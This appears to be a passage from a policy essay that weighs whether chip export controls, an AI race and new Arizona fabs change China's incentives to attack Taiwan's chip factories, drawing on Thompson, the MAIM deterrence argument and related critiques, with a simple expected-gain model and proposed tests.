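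Thompson also thought China might have a motive to destroy Taiwan's older fabs. Cars, appliances and weapons use huge numbers of simple chips, and TSMC makes many of them in factories it paid off long ago. In 2019 China made 23% of the oldest types, while the United States made 9%. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, China would therefore find it easier to keep making everyday goods than the United States would. Even so, Thompson doubted there would be a war, because the American and Chinese economies depended so much on each other.

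Thompson took the argument further in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025). He argued that China had reason to wait while its army and industry were growing stronger relative to America's, but that waiting becomes dangerous for China if the United States is about to get AI that matters in war and China is cut off. He proposed letting Huawei use TSMC again and letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, while tightening controls on chipmaking tools so that China would still need Taiwan. The United States would also subsidise its own fabs. For the same reason, Thompson welcomed the Trump administration's move to sell Nvidia chips to China in a January 2026 Stratechery article.

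Econlib's *Unintended consequences of sanctions* took up the argument, and others have challenged it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. An issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics think tank, attributes the disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI will transform the world. If that happens within two or three years, keeping chips from China could limit how much advanced AI it can run at the decisive moment, but if it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then.

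Pham and Scholten partly agree with Thompson. They think broad controls push China to become self-sufficient, which leaves it with less to lose by attacking Taiwan. But they want to let controls expire under clear conditions, and they admit that their case assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects an attack soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead.

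Another problem with Thompson's plan is that China may refuse to become dependent again. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only when leaders expect it to continue. After years of changing American rules, Chinese leaders have little reason to expect that. Beijing is already holding back imports of Nvidia's H200. Domino Theory suggests one reason is that the American government reviews each order, and so learns which Chinese companies are buying chips and how many.

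China still has some need for TSMC, however. If the estimates are right, renting and smuggling supply about half of China's AI compute, mostly from chips that TSMC made. By Thompson's reasoning, the November restrictions on renting weaken China's motive to leave the fabs alone. Supporters of the restrictions should consider this drawback, though it is probably small compared with everything else Beijing would weigh before starting a war.

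An attack on the fabs might also hurt China's position in the AI race. The United States would probably keep its lead in AI compute for years. The attack would also set a precedent for treating chip factories as legitimate targets, and China's own factories are within range of American missiles.

### Sabotage and the AI race

*Superintelligence Strategy* explains why an AI race could give each side a reason to attack the other's chip supply. It was written by Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They think no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone could die. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project before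 it succeeds. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They describe increasingly aggressive steps a state could take. It might begin by spying on developers, then secretly damage training runs or the factories that make AI chips. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants. It could later resort to missile strikes, but they think this would probably be unnecessary.

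Hendrycks and colleagues say many analysts put the chance of China invading Taiwan within ten years in double digits. They fear an invasion could give China a decisive lead in AI, so they propose building advanced fabs in Western countries.

Together, these arguments suggest a motive for attacking Taiwan that is unrelated to unification. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on American soil, but disabling the fabs in Taiwan would let China slow every American developer at once without striking the United States. Domino Theory suggests that China might do this through a cyberattack that quietly spoiled TSMC's production, which would do China much less political damage than an invasion.

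Stopping Taiwan's fabs would take time to slow American AI development, because chips already in American data centres would keep running. An attack on Taiwan therefore could not stop a project months away from superintelligence, and would be more useful to a government that looked several years ahead and acted early. Fabs in Arizona would weaken this motive for attacking Taiwan, because China could no longer cut off America's chip supply without attacking the United States itself. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could continue, since China could still threaten the data centres.

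IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into three steps. China has to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, China has to be willing to sabotage the American project, and the United States has to back down rather than risk a world war. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of being true given the previous ones, the United States would hold back in 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In another 15%, China would be ready to act and the United States would not back down (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), which could start a war.

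Other critics also warn of escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that deterrence could lead to military conflict. They also expect it to slow AI rather than stop it, because chips and methods would keep improving. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. War games show what players consider plausible, but players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

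In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the American or Chinese government would start a war only to stop the other's AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computer research. But they might take that risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. That seems more plausible than an attack meant only to stop AI, because the two governments would already have other reasons to fight.

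### What an attacker might gain and lose

A simple calculation can show how these motives fit together. Compared with leaving things as they are, China's expected gain from attacking Taiwan is

gain = p × V − C − S + D

Here p is the chance of success and V is the value China places on controlling Taiwan. C is the cost of the war apart from chips, S is the cost to China of losing Taiwan's chips, and D is the benefit of slowing American AI. The numbers below are invented, with V set at 100 and C at 60:

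| Situation | p | S | D | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy from TSMC, and AI matters little | 50% | 15 | 5 | −20 |
| China is cut off, and AI matters little | 50% | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| China can buy from TSMC, and leaders fear losing the AI race | 50% | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| China is cut off, and leaders fear losing the AI race | 50% | 5 | 20 | +5 |
| The same, but Arizona supplies much of America's need | 50% | 5 | 8 | −7 |
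| The same, but the United States is also less willing to fight | 65% | 5 | 8 | +8 |

In this example, the cut-off and the AI race together make an attack worthwhile, but neither is enough alone. The Arizona fabs take 12 points off the benefit of slowing American AI. This makes war less attractive, unless the fabs also weaken American support enough to raise China's chance of success by more than 12 percentage points.

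In the formula, cutting China off lowers S by 10 points, which makes an attack more attractive. To show that export controls make an attack less attractive overall, their supporters would have to prove that the controls keep China's army from getting better AI and so reduce its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

China would gain from attacking in every row if V were 200 and lose in every row if V were 50, so chips would not affect the decision in either case. Chips can change the decision only if Chinese leaders think the other gains and losses are close to balanced.

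Outsiders can estimate S from trade figures, although a war would disrupt much more than trade with Taiwan. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows V, and even Xi may have only a rough idea of p. D depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, which could change within months if an American company announced a breakthrough.

### Could Taiwan help enforce a slowdown?

Dependence on one manufacturer would help governments that wanted to slow AI down together, because they could verify a quota on new AI chips by monitoring little more than that company and Huawei's suppliers.

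More fabs in more countries would give more governments the chance to break the agreement. If each government had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, an agreement that relied on three governments would have a 73% chance of holding. The Arizona fabs make less difference than that suggests, because TSMC would run them too and the United States already has a lot of influence over which customers TSMC may serve. New fabs owned by other companies under other governments would be a bigger problem.

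Moving production would matter more for whether China trusted the agreement. At present, China could respond to American cheating by threatening the supply of chips from Taiwan. This is a dangerous way to enforce an agreement, but it means the United States can't be sure of winning a long race. If factories in Arizona made all the chips American developers needed, China would lose that leverage and might demand stricter inspections of American data centres instead.

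Including Taiwan in a treaty would also be difficult, because China opposes official agreements between Taiwan and countries that recognise Beijing. Governments might instead have to deal with TSMC as a company, or restrict sales of ASML's machines. Sales restrictions would limit new fabs in any country but not existing ones.

Decisions about fabs may also come too late to matter. If AI begins to do most AI research before about 2028, the important factories are already running. If AI spreads slowly instead, chips will tend to go to the highest bidder, and countries may gain more from using AI well than from making the hardware.

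But AI could also advance at a pace between these two extremes, and some policies take effect faster than new fabs. Limits on chip sales can affect AI development within one or two years, and limits on chipmaking tools within perhaps five, so both could still shape who has compute in the early 2030s. This is a good argument that export controls matter, but a weaker one for new fabs. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years, so a fab announced now probably wouldn't help with a slowdown or a war before the 2030s.

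### Testing the predictions

The timing of Chinese military exercises offers some evidence about China's motives. China held its largest exercises around Taiwan in decades in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei. The main American chip controls came two months later, so they can't have caused those exercises. Researchers could check whether later exercises followed new chip restrictions or political events. If China increases military pressure soon after the November rental rule without a political provocation, that would support Thompson's argument.

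It would help even more to know what Chinese leaders think about advanced AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether Xi expects AGI soon, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the likelihood of Chinese sabotage as an open question. Intelligence agencies may know more. If Chinese military planners began to discuss attacking TSMC's fabs to stop American AI, and not just capturing them or losing them in a war, there would be much more reason to worry about an attack meant to deny the United States chips.

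The effect on American commitment is easier to study. Pollsters could tell some Americans that Arizona will soon make most of the country's advanced chips, tell others that Taiwan will keep making them, and ask both groups whether the United States should defend the island. Politicians don't always follow public opinion, so researchers should also watch whether Congress becomes less willing to arm Taiwan as the Arizona fabs open. If support barely changes, Taiwan has much less to fear from losing factories.
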